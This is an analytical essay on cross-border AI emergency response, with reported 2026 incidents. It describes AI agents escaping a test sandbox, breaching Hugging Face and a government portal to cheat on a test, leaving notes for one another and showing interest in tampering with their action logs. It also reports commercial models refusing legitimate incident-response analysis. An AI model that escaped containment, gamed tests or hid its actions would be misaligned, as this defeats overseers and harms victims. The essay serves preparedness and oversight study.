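# Emergency response to extreme AI risks that cross borders: why states cannot manage alone, what is missing, and what a timely collective response would need

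## What is an AI emergency, and what does it take to respond to one?

AI emergency response is the part of AI governance that deals with harm already under way or about to begin, when an AI system, or someone using one, threatens serious damage and people have hours or days to stop it. The field borrows its methods from disaster relief, public health, nuclear safety and cybersecurity, and it is still small. Companies and governments have put most of their effort into prevention, through testing, usage rules and security. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) examined the safety policies of leading AI companies and found little on how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would act together if prevention failed. Mengesha still regards prevention as the better investment against the worst outcomes. But even a safeguard that works 99 per cent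 of the time is unlikely to stop everything, and a society that cannot respond to emergencies depends entirely on its safeguards.

### Incidents, emergencies and crises

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or nearly does. Official definitions vary in what they include, as The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* shows. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, counts only events that have caused harm, and uses "hazard" for circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes alleged harms and near misses. The European Union's AI Act defines a narrower class, "serious incidents", that covers deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and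 serious damage to property or the environment.

The broad version is more useful for emergency work because a near miss may be the only warning anyone gets. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case. Security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The database held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million digital keys that let programs log in. Little harm followed, but an attacker with the same keys could have done a great deal.

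An AI emergency is an AI incident that needs action within hours or days to prevent severe harm. Urgency distinguishes it from other incidents more than the size of the harm does. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues call this kind of harm a standing condition, meaning one with no clear beginning or end and no single event to respond to. It needs steady regulation and medical attention rather than an emergency response.

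An emergency becomes a crisis when it grows beyond what the bodies responsible for it can handle and the harm spreads through a society. Gomez and colleagues credit Nguyen (2025), writing for the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, with distinguishing incidents, emergencies and crises and with proposing crisis preparedness as a goal of governance. A crisis is transnational when its causes, effects or remedies lie in several countries, so that no single government has authority over all of it.

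In the first hours, nobody may know which of these they are facing. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out that the early signs of an AI emergency would probably look like an ordinary outage or break-in. Proof that AI played a part might come late or never, so the definition of an emergency in Global Biz Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency* includes cases where people only suspect AI. That seems right, since a definition that required proof would leave out the hours when action helps most. It also requires the event to exceed any single country's capacity to respond. This goes too far, because an emergency can start inside one company's data centre, and a government that acts quickly may be able to end it there.

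### Weights and compute

Responders' options depend heavily on where a model is and who holds it. A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model if they also have the necessary compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and operate AI systems. Frontier developers, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, mostly keep their weights to themselves and let customers use the models over the internet. This lets them watch for suspicious use, close an account, add a filter or withdraw the model altogether.

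None of this works on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) note in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that such models are also harder to monitor, since people can modify them with little oversight. A stolen closed model is in much the same position, except that only the thief may know where the copies are. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warned the US government in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that a leak or theft of a powerful model's weights could badly weaken its ability to respond. Compute is then the main thing left to act on. A very large model needs many chips, which are housed in buildings under some government's jurisdiction. But a small model can run on a single desktop computer, so acting on compute is close to useless against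 it.

### Four extreme scenarios

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself out of its developer's systems and onto rented cloud computers. Someone would have to notice, and an agency would have to take responsibility for the response. That agency would need legal power to obtain access from the cloud provider and to order a shutdown.

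Wasil and colleagues imagined how a company might reach that point. In their scenario, a developer under competitive pressure hands much of its research to a new model, which speeds the work up tenfold. Tests suggest that the model is close to being able to deceive its overseers, can recognise when it is being tested, and can find holes in the software that contains it. The company carries on because it fears that a less cautious rival will overtake it. The scenario is illustrative and rests on stated assumptions, including that developers may fail to control their systems' goals. It is useful for emergency planning because the danger builds for some time inside one firm, where outsiders cannot see it. Not every loss of control ends in disaster. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades such events in three degrees, the mildest of which, "deviation", causes some harm or inconvenience but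 is not severe.

In a second group of scenarios, AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons. In Wasil and colleagues' version, users bypass the safeguards of a publicly released model and develop a biological weapon with its help. A real case shows how unclear AI's role could be. Indian authorities broke up an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison from castor beans. One of the accused already knew some toxicology, and investigators had not confirmed that AI played any part. Gomez and colleagues applied their test for international escalation (passing an incident up to a body with wider authority) and ruled the case out because it had no confirmed link to AI.

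Among AI emergencies, an AI-driven cyberattack on infrastructure has the closest precedent. In 2025 a Chinese-linked group, GTG-1002, used Claude Code, a programming tool from the frontier developer Anthropic, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. An intruder who can copy files from a power company's network may also be able to shut down equipment. If the intruder runs an open-weight or stolen model, no developer could notice the attack or cut off access.

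A cascading failure can happen without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike grounded flights, disrupted hospitals and paralysed financial institutions around the world. AI did not cause it, but *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* uses it to illustrate how one flaw could stop many sectors at once if they rely on the same few AI models and cloud providers. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* adds the possibility that widely used AI agents interact in ways nobody foresaw. The outcome also depends heavily on conditions at the time. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes how crises become entangled when a fast trigger, such as a technical failure, coincides with a slow-moving weakness, such as dependence on scarce resources.

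Real events may not fit neatly into one of these groups. Mengesha's examples are a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety procedures and a model that escapes but fails to improve itself, which leaves everyone unsure how dangerous it is. The lists also differ between authors. Mengesha and colleagues do not treat cascades as a separate class, and they include the concentration of power, in which a person or group uses AI to gain control over others.

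### How large is a catastrophe?

Writers on extreme AI risk use "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) define it as an exceptionally destructive event that persistently affects many people over a wide area, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They consider this consistent with the most severe tier in China's natural disaster relief plan and with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the 2025 California law that requires frontier developers to report certain incidents. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

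The two thresholds are close and both are low, since a single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. Mengesha and colleagues grade their scenarios on a scale that starts with systemic or national harm, rises to global catastrophe and ends with threats to humanity's existence, so an event could meet the Californian threshold and still belong at or below the bottom of their scale. Two officials who agree that they must prepare for "catastrophic AI risk" may therefore have different events in mind, one a bad industrial accident and the other the end of civilisation. The thresholds are also a poor guide to when to act. If a thief copies a model's weights, the best day to start looking for the copies may be the day of the theft, before it has hurt anyone.

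### The four phases of emergency management

Emergency managers divide their work into phases. Chinese law uses four: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues explain that China's cybersecurity standards committee has applied the same four to generative AI, and that China's national emergency plan now mentions AI alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

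Prevention and preparedness both take place before an emergency, but they are separate jobs. Prevention makes an emergency less likely. For AI, it means testing models for dangerous capabilities, building in safeguards and securing the model weights. Preparedness means assuming that an emergency will happen anyway, and so deciding who leads, settling legal powers, collecting the right telephone numbers and holding drills. Zhang and colleagues compare prevention to fire-resistant building codes and preparedness to fire escapes. They say they are interested in prevention, although their paper's title refers to emergency preparedness. Wasil and colleagues also count prevention as part of preparedness, alongside hotlines and drills. A government programme labelled "preparedness" may therefore include no plans for responding to an emergency.

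Early warning for AI means noticing that a model has become dangerous or that someone is misusing it. The Chinese guidance recommends automatic, real-time monitoring of user inputs and model outputs. Developers also repeat their capability tests as a model changes. Somani and colleagues warn that a model may behave differently under test than in use, and that independent evaluators check only a limited part of the developers' work. Companies control most of the tools for detecting AI dangers, whereas a government can install its own river gauges to warn of floods.

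The first step is containment, or stopping a system or an attack from spreading or doing further harm. A developer may suspend accounts or take a model offline, a cloud provider may shut off the machines running a stray copy, or a hospital may disconnect an infected network. At the same time, investigators work on attribution, which means finding out which system caused the incident and which person or organisation is responsible for it. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient against a system that has escaped control, and they warn that containment may fail if the system acquires significant resources before anyone notices. Much of the response may have little to do with computers. After a biological attack, for example, doctors and laboratories would do most of the work, whatever part AI had played.

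Recovery depends partly on whether an incident can be undone, which Gomez and colleagues judge by asking whether anyone can contain it, whether people can regain control, whether engineers can restore the technical systems, and whether society can return to its earlier state. A power grid might meet all four conditions within weeks of a cyberattack. A dangerous model whose weights have spread across the internet cannot be contained, so governments would have to live with it, perhaps by better protecting whatever it can attack. Recovery also includes finding out what went wrong, but methods for learning from AI incidents are immature or missing, according to The Future Society.

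### A plan and a capacity

Response capacity means the people, powers, tools, plans and contacts that a government or body can use in time once an emergency begins. The hard part is timing, because noticing, deciding and acting must together take less time than the harm takes to become irreversible. If damage spreads within a day and government lawyers need three days to establish whether a minister may order a data centre to shut down, the order would come too late even if the minister has the power to give it. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* predicts that AI failures will spread in minutes, where industrial accidents take hours or days. The speed would surely vary, since a laboratory still needs time to grow a pathogen, however good the AI's advice.

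Mengesha and colleagues make a related distinction between capability and capacity. They use "capability" to mean an action paired with a target, such as containing a deployed model or cutting off compute, and "capacity" to mean how much of that capability a particular government has. A small team can list capabilities in a few weeks, but building capacity takes staff, law and practice.

Many organisations appear to have written emergency plans but done little to prepare to use them. In December 2025, The Future Society gathered 36 experts from 12 countries in London, including people from governments, frontier developers and national AI safety institutes. According to its account of their discussion, plans remain untested, staff have had no training or have forgotten it, nobody has mapped which teams depend on which, and procedures go out of date as models improve. Aviation and nuclear power,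 by contrast, make exercises compulsory. This evidence comes from a private discussion whose participants may not all have agreed, and the account gives no figure for how many plans would fail.

Even a plan that a government takes seriously may not fit the emergency that occurs. An influenza pandemic topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that came was COVID-19, which people without symptoms could pass on. The preparations had not allowed for that, so a drill based on the influenza plan would have rehearsed the wrong response. This is why Mengesha and colleagues want governments to test their capabilities against a wide range of scenarios, not just the most likely one.

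Outsiders have trouble telling a plan from a working ability to respond. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of governance arrangements, at least covers the two separately. It records whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have explicit arrangements to coordinate, whether they have held an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, and whether they review incidents afterwards. Its evidence comes from official websites, exercise reports, incident notices and similar sources. The index would probably miss a secret exercise, and a published report that an exercise took place may not show whether the participants completed it in time.

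## What have the incidents of 2026 shown about response?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The damage was small, but in late September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was still calling the incident the most severe the company had seen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published accounts with dates and times, which together give unusually good evidence of how long people take to notice an AI system acting outside their control, stop it and find out where it came from.

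### How long the breach lasted

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on a sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off from the internet. The agents escaped the sandbox by exploiting flaws in a program that supplied them with software packages. They then sought the test answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold.

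Press accounts differ on how long the attack lasted. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates it from 9 to 13 July. The Reuters article *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai) puts the first escape attempt at around 9 July and the intrusion at 11 to 13 July. Other reports give a length of four and a half days.

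The companies' own records show that the accounts measure different things. OpenAI's technical report dates the agents' first contact with the internet that month to just after midnight, Universal Time, on 8 July. Hugging Face's timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, covers actions from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, according to passages quoted on a links page, skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The figure of four and a half days comes from that period. The agents spent only about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face, which fits OpenAI's record that they first extracted data from Hugging Face's production servers early on 11 July.

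| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to reach the internet and fails |
| 26 May | Agents get through, and an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds and repairs a takeover of the package program, then resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
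| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
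| 25 September | OpenAI discloses further incidents and, within hours, pauses training of its latest models |

### Who noticed first

Hugging Face was the first to recognise an attack, although OpenAI had received earlier warnings. By mid-May, OpenAI's agents were leaving notes for one another in the package program. The people who investigated the 27 June alert traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop. A week later, the agents' activity made the package program stop working altogether. Staff took it offline, found that agents had gained administrator access, rebuilt it and told its manufacturer about the flaw. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had internet access again within about a day.

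OpenAI says its incident response leads did not understand at the time what the notes meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing, and failing to act on, several warning signs. OpenAI also believes that the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but the June alert also reached a human, who had no rule requiring a test to be stopped for such behaviour. OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviour requires escalation and who may halt the work. It is also building a system that ends a test automatically if staff do not answer an alert.

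Several of Hugging Face's security tools picked up signs of the intrusion, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), but nobody connected them as the attack escalated on Saturday 11 July. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Software that uses a language model to sort security alerts eventually flagged the break-in, and the security team cut off network access on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

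Hugging Face contained the attack on its own servers without help from the developer and without knowing who or what the attacker was. That is encouraging, since attribution often takes longer than responders can wait. Containment worked because Hugging Face controlled the machines under attack.

### A week without a culprit

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The company could not identify the underlying model, which might have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model with none.

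OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. Satter and colleagues' sources said the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July. This fits OpenAI's account if the sources meant the first contact about OpenAI's part in the hack. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because it knew its attacker had them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence.

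The source therefore stayed unknown for about a week after Hugging Face ended the intrusion, and for nine days after it began. Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the information needed to identify it. Once they shared what they knew, they identified it in less than a day, and OpenAI told the public the day after. If the attacker had used an open-weight model, Hugging Face would have had no developer to share information with. During that week, a government could not have ruled out a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service as the attacker. If the target had been a power grid, ministers might have had to decide how to treat another country without knowing whether it was responsible.

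### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

To work out what the attacker had done, Hugging Face had to go through a log of more than 17,000 actions, far too many to reconstruct quickly by hand. Forlini reports that it first turned to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. The analysis involved submitting real attack commands, and Hugging Face said the safeguards on commercial models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker."

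The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face estimates that using AI cut the analysis from days to hours.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the attack, but does not say that the model helped to stop one. Some people in China gave the model too much credit. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* describes how they contrasted a reckless American developer with a victim that used a Chinese model to patch its security. Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare by choosing and checking a capable model that they can run themselves, but it does not argue against safeguards on commercial models. Responders benefit from the developer's lack of control over an open-weight model, because no company can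 refuse them service in the middle of an emergency. A government that bars its agencies from using Chinese software would need to have another open-weight model ready.

A second remedy is for developers to vet defenders in advance and give them fewer restrictions. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted cyber defenders, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Advance vetting would help organisations that enrol before an attack, but a hospital or water company that has never heard of such a programme would still be refused help.

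### How long it took to stop the model

Containment at OpenAI took longer than at Hugging Face, although OpenAI owned the model and controlled the machines. The alert came shortly after noon on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In between, agents obtained passwords and keys from OpenAI's cloud systems and took full control of one of its servers. A different internal model did some of this, having found and reused material that the earlier agents left behind.

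On 20 July OpenAI blocked the test completely and cut the research environment's network access. By 23 July it believed it had shut down work on the main model's whole family and locked up the weights. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found another saved version still running and shut it down. A company that loses track of a version of its model for several days in its own research systems would struggle to assure a government that it had found every copy of a stolen model.

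The halt on 25 July covered one research model and others derived from it. The September pause was broader and included OpenAI's latest models. It came within hours of the company disclosing that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US federal websites. At the Department of Education, the agents found keys for accessing government data but gathered only public information. In another case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without instructions to do so. OpenAI warned both agencies.

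The pause seems to have had a different immediate cause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked the pause to an escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September, and that a kill switch failed. If so, OpenAI's containment failed again two months after the company began tightening it. OpenAI promised to resume only once it had further safeguards in place, and said it expected to have to pause again.

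### Had the agent "gone rogue"?

The British computer scientist Alan Woodward disputes that the agent had "gone rogue", and a good deal of evidence supports him. OpenAI had told its models to find and exploit security flaws, removed some of their safeguards, and trained the main model to be persistent. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. A Hugging Face engineer also noticed that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

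OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behaviour and found that roughly 1,200 agents were involved. According to ChinaTalk's account of the investigation, none of them alerted a human, and at least a fifth showed an interest in tampering with the records of their actions.

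Woodward's objection matters more for explaining the event and assigning blame than for responding to it. Whatever the cause, the agents operated outside anyone's control for several days, and Hugging Face had to remove them from its servers. But the breach met only half of the usual definition of loss of control, because people regained control by fairly ordinary means. An agent that interfered with its own records would be a problem for responders, who rely on logs to find out what it has touched.

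The independent investigators did not examine how OpenAI responded. Most of what is known about the response comes from OpenAI, though Hugging Face and the people who spoke to Reuters confirmed some dates. OpenAI has been fairly candid about its mistakes, but it chose what to publish.

### What governments did

One of Satter and colleagues' sources said that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about its agents. The FBI declined to comment, and the reporters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. Nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that any government helped to contain the attack or identify its source.

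Governments acted afterwards. On 23 July, two members of the US Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. A day later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the breach. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, issued an advisory on defensive measures for organisations, such as regularly replacing login credentials and dividing up internal networks.

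Fortune (2026) reports that in early August the US administration met the leading developers to discuss a framework under which they would submit new models for government review 30 days before release. The administration did not disclose the details. Such a review might be useful, but it would probably not have caught the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release that model.

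### The Australian government portal

On 18 June, five weeks before the Australian notice of 24 July, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and neither OpenAI nor the government knew.

As part of an internal evaluation, OpenAI asked an AI agent to research public spending on medicines. Some of the information was restricted on a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and the agent got around the restriction. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), it read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The government found no sign that the agent had reached personal medical data. OpenAI described the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) calls the incident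 possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, while reviewing past activity by its models. It told Services Australia on 10 September, by emailing a public mailbox that researchers use to report security flaws. The agency passed the message to the Signals Directorate on 15 September. Australia's cyber specialists therefore heard of the break-in 89 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to notice it and another 30 to tell anyone in Australia, and the government took five to pass the message to the specialists.

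The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Altman about the delay and made the incident public on 23 September. He also said the agent might have affected three other government websites. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reports that the authorities are investigating why their own systems failed to detect the intrusion.

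The incident did little harm, and part of the delay may reflect how minor it looked to OpenAI. But the company took a month to send an email about a breach it already knew of, and it sent that email to an address meant for routine reports. Hugging Face had noticed the attack on its systems and looked for the source, whereas the Australian victim noticed nothing, so the response depended on a foreign company examining its own records and deciding whom to tell. No one knows how many similar intrusions remain undiscovered.

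### The PHP flaws

Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

Researchers who find a flaw like this normally keep it quiet until a fix is ready, so defenders get a head start. This time word leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes widespread fear that attackers using AI would work out how to exploit the flaws before websites could protect themselves. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily restricted access to their sites.

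By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK, in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), found no reports of mass exploitation. The fixes may have arrived just in time, the precautions may have helped, or the attackers may have been slower than people feared, but it is hard to know.

Unlike the breach of Hugging Face, this emergency could not be ended in one place. A fix protects a website only after its operator installs it, and the operators are spread across every country. Those who could not install it at once could limit access to their sites, though this would inconvenience their users. That is tolerable for an encyclopedia for a day or so, but it would be much harder for a hospital or a payment system.

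### The cryptographic weaknesses

A leak was also a worry in December, when it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

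The companies responded on 5 December with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They see no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), wants careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This argument seems persuasive, at least about how long secrecy can last. If two American companies can find a weakness with their models, a developer elsewhere may find it within months, and the time in between is best spent replacing whatever is vulnerable.

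But replacing the cryptography means telling people about the weakness, and somebody has to decide whom to tell. Banks and governments worldwide rely on much the same cryptography. If only the US government knows of a weakness, other countries cannot start protecting themselves. If it tells thirty governments, the risk of a leak rises, and the PHP episode suggests what might follow. The NSA, as gatekeeper, both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, so it may have reasons to keep a weakness secret. An ally that suspected this might trust the next American warning less. At their September summit, the US and Chinese presidents agreed to share information about AI dangers, but both sides would be uncomfortable sharing a weakness that either could use for espionage.

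### From contained cases to an extreme one

All three cases ended with limited harm, partly because of circumstances that might not exist in an extreme emergency. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for test answers. They ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could switch them off, and the company cooperated once it understood what had happened. The PHP flaws could be fixed. As far as anyone has said, no hostile actors knew about the cryptographic weaknesses yet.

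The speed of events at Hugging Face is the most worrying evidence. The agents gained extensive control of its systems in about half a day, over a weekend, and the company cut them off on the Monday. An attacker that wanted to destroy the systems would have had time to do so. Better alerts might have let the company respond many hours sooner, but the incident suggests that an organisation without good security staff could lose its systems before it knew it was under attack.

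Slow responses to minor incidents are weak evidence of how quickly people would act in a major one, because people respond to the harm they see. An attack that cut power to a city would get attention much sooner than one that copied some datasets, and OpenAI might have called Canberra within the hour if its agent had shut down a hospital. The slow responses are stronger evidence about detection, because a dangerous intruder might also do no visible damage at first, giving nobody a reason to hurry.

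The cases offer almost no evidence for or against governments' ability to take command. No government had to order a data centre to shut down, trace a model across several countries or choose between conflicting accounts of who was responsible. The companies and website operators contained the incidents on systems they owned.

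## Why can one state not manage such an emergency alone?

OpenAI and Hugging Face could end the July breach because each controlled the machines it needed to switch off. A government has much wider powers than a company, but most of those powers apply only within its borders. If a harmful AI system runs on computers abroad, the government has to persuade someone else to act.

A state may be unable to manage such an emergency alone for four reasons. The means of stopping the harm may be in several countries. The harm may spread faster than those countries can agree on a response. They may not know whether the cause is an accident or an attack. And one unprepared country may undo the work of the rest. None of these reasons applies to every emergency.

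### Who has authority over what

Suppose a thief steals the weights of an American company's model and sells them to a gang in a second country. The gang rents servers in a third country, through a reseller registered in a fourth, and uses the model to attack hospitals in Germany and Brazil. German officials can help their own hospitals disconnect infected machines, but they cannot order the data centre to shut down, make the reseller name its customer or require the developer's engineers to explain what the model can do. The American government can question the developer, but it may have no more power over the data centre than Germany has. The third country's government has that power, but it may have no victims at home and little reason to hurry.

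Ordinary AI products already cross borders in this way. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an open-weight model from the United States. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, local authorities can pursue the firm, but the American developer's legal responsibility is unsettled. Tran's subject is compensation, which courts can take years to decide, whereas in an emergency officials would need to know the same day who could give orders to whom. Tran also writes that catastrophic AI harms would exceed any single state's capacity, but this is part of the paper's definition of such harms, not evidence about real emergencies.

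In *The New World of Crises and Crisis Management*, the political scientist Arjen Boin (2009) calls a crisis "transboundary" when it threatens several vital systems at once and its causes or remedies are unclear. The boundaries may separate industries or government agencies as well as countries. The respiratory disease SARS, for example, spread from southern China to at least 37 countries before doctors understood it, and it damaged tourism as well as health. Such a crisis has no single site around which to organise a response. Boin argues that this leaves nobody with clear authority, because nobody knows who is responsible for the crisis.

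Governments normally deal with unclear responsibility by negotiating who does what or by putting one body in charge. Boin (2018), in *The Transboundary Crisis*, argues that neither works well across borders. Negotiation takes time, and someone first has to work out who the parties are. Putting one body in charge requires governments to give up power just when the stakes are highest. The EU's border agency, Frontex, achieved little during the 2015 migration crisis, and Boin points out that EU agencies of this kind never received the power to make decisions.

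Boin seems too pessimistic about negotiation. Boin's own article accepts that negotiation may work among people who quickly come to trust each other, and OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source of the July breach in less than a day once they had compared their evidence. But both companies wanted to find the source, whereas a government that receives a foreign request to search a data centre may suspect a pretext for spying.

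### Harm that spreads faster than governments act

Even governments that want to help each other need time to find the right official abroad, explain the evidence and establish that the law allows what they are asking for. Formal requests for legal assistance, which police use to obtain evidence from other countries, commonly take months. A telephone call between ministers is much quicker, but the ministers still need to know what is happening. When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, the US government had a new operations centre with hundreds of specialists to assemble an accurate picture of any disaster. According to Boin, federal authorities still took more than 24 hours to understand that New Orleans was under water, even though they were dealing with one country and one language, and the flood was visible from the air.

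Delay can make an emergency much larger. If a harmful process doubles in size every six hours, a government that acts after 24 hours faces a problem 16 times its original size. A government that acts after 96 hours faces one 65,536 times its original size, so taking four times as long to respond makes the task about 4,000 times bigger.

Such doubling could not continue for long, however. Suppose a large model is copying itself and each copy needs eight advanced chips. After 96 hours the copies would occupy about 524,000 chips. Stanford HAI (2026), a university research institute, puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. The copies would therefore need about 3 per cent of the total, and nearly all of it 30 hours later. Cloud companies would surely notice well before then. Malicious software that runs on ordinary computers could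 spread further, but it would eventually run out of vulnerable machines.

The doubling calculation is a fair guide only to the early stage of something that spreads. Some harms do not double. A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once, and a power failure may do much of its damage in the first minutes. Harm also may not rise in proportion to the number of copies, since ten thousand idle copies could do less damage than one that has got into a bank's systems. When something is spreading, though, each hour saved early on matters a great deal, and governments are likely to spend those hours finding out whom to contact.

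### An accident that looks like an attack

Boin notes that it is rarely clear who or what is behind a cyber disruption. AI makes this harder because there is more to identify. In the hospital example, investigators might trace the attack to a server in one country, recognise a model from another and never find the gang in a third. Each clue would point to a different government. An agent that had escaped from a test might also leave much the same traces as one working for an intelligence service. The intruder at Hugging Face turned out to come from another company's test.

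Suppose an American company's experimental agent disrupted an electricity network in China. Chinese officials would see a skilled intrusion coming from American servers. The US government might say this was an accident, but it would probably say the same after a deliberate attack. To prove its case, it might have to hand over records that show how an advanced American model works, and that even the company might not yet understand. Meanwhile, Chinese officials might retaliate or refuse American technical help, even if the Americans were the only people who knew how to stop the agent.

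Tran expects the economic and security stakes of a fast, complex crisis to tempt states to act alone, although the danger may also push them to cooperate. It is hard to say how often an accident would lead to a serious misjudgement. Governments have faced anonymous hacking for decades, generally without going to war over it. A victim can contain an attack without knowing who is behind it, as Hugging Face did. Attribution becomes urgent when the victim cannot reach the source and needs another government's help, because that government may also be the main suspect.

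### The least prepared country

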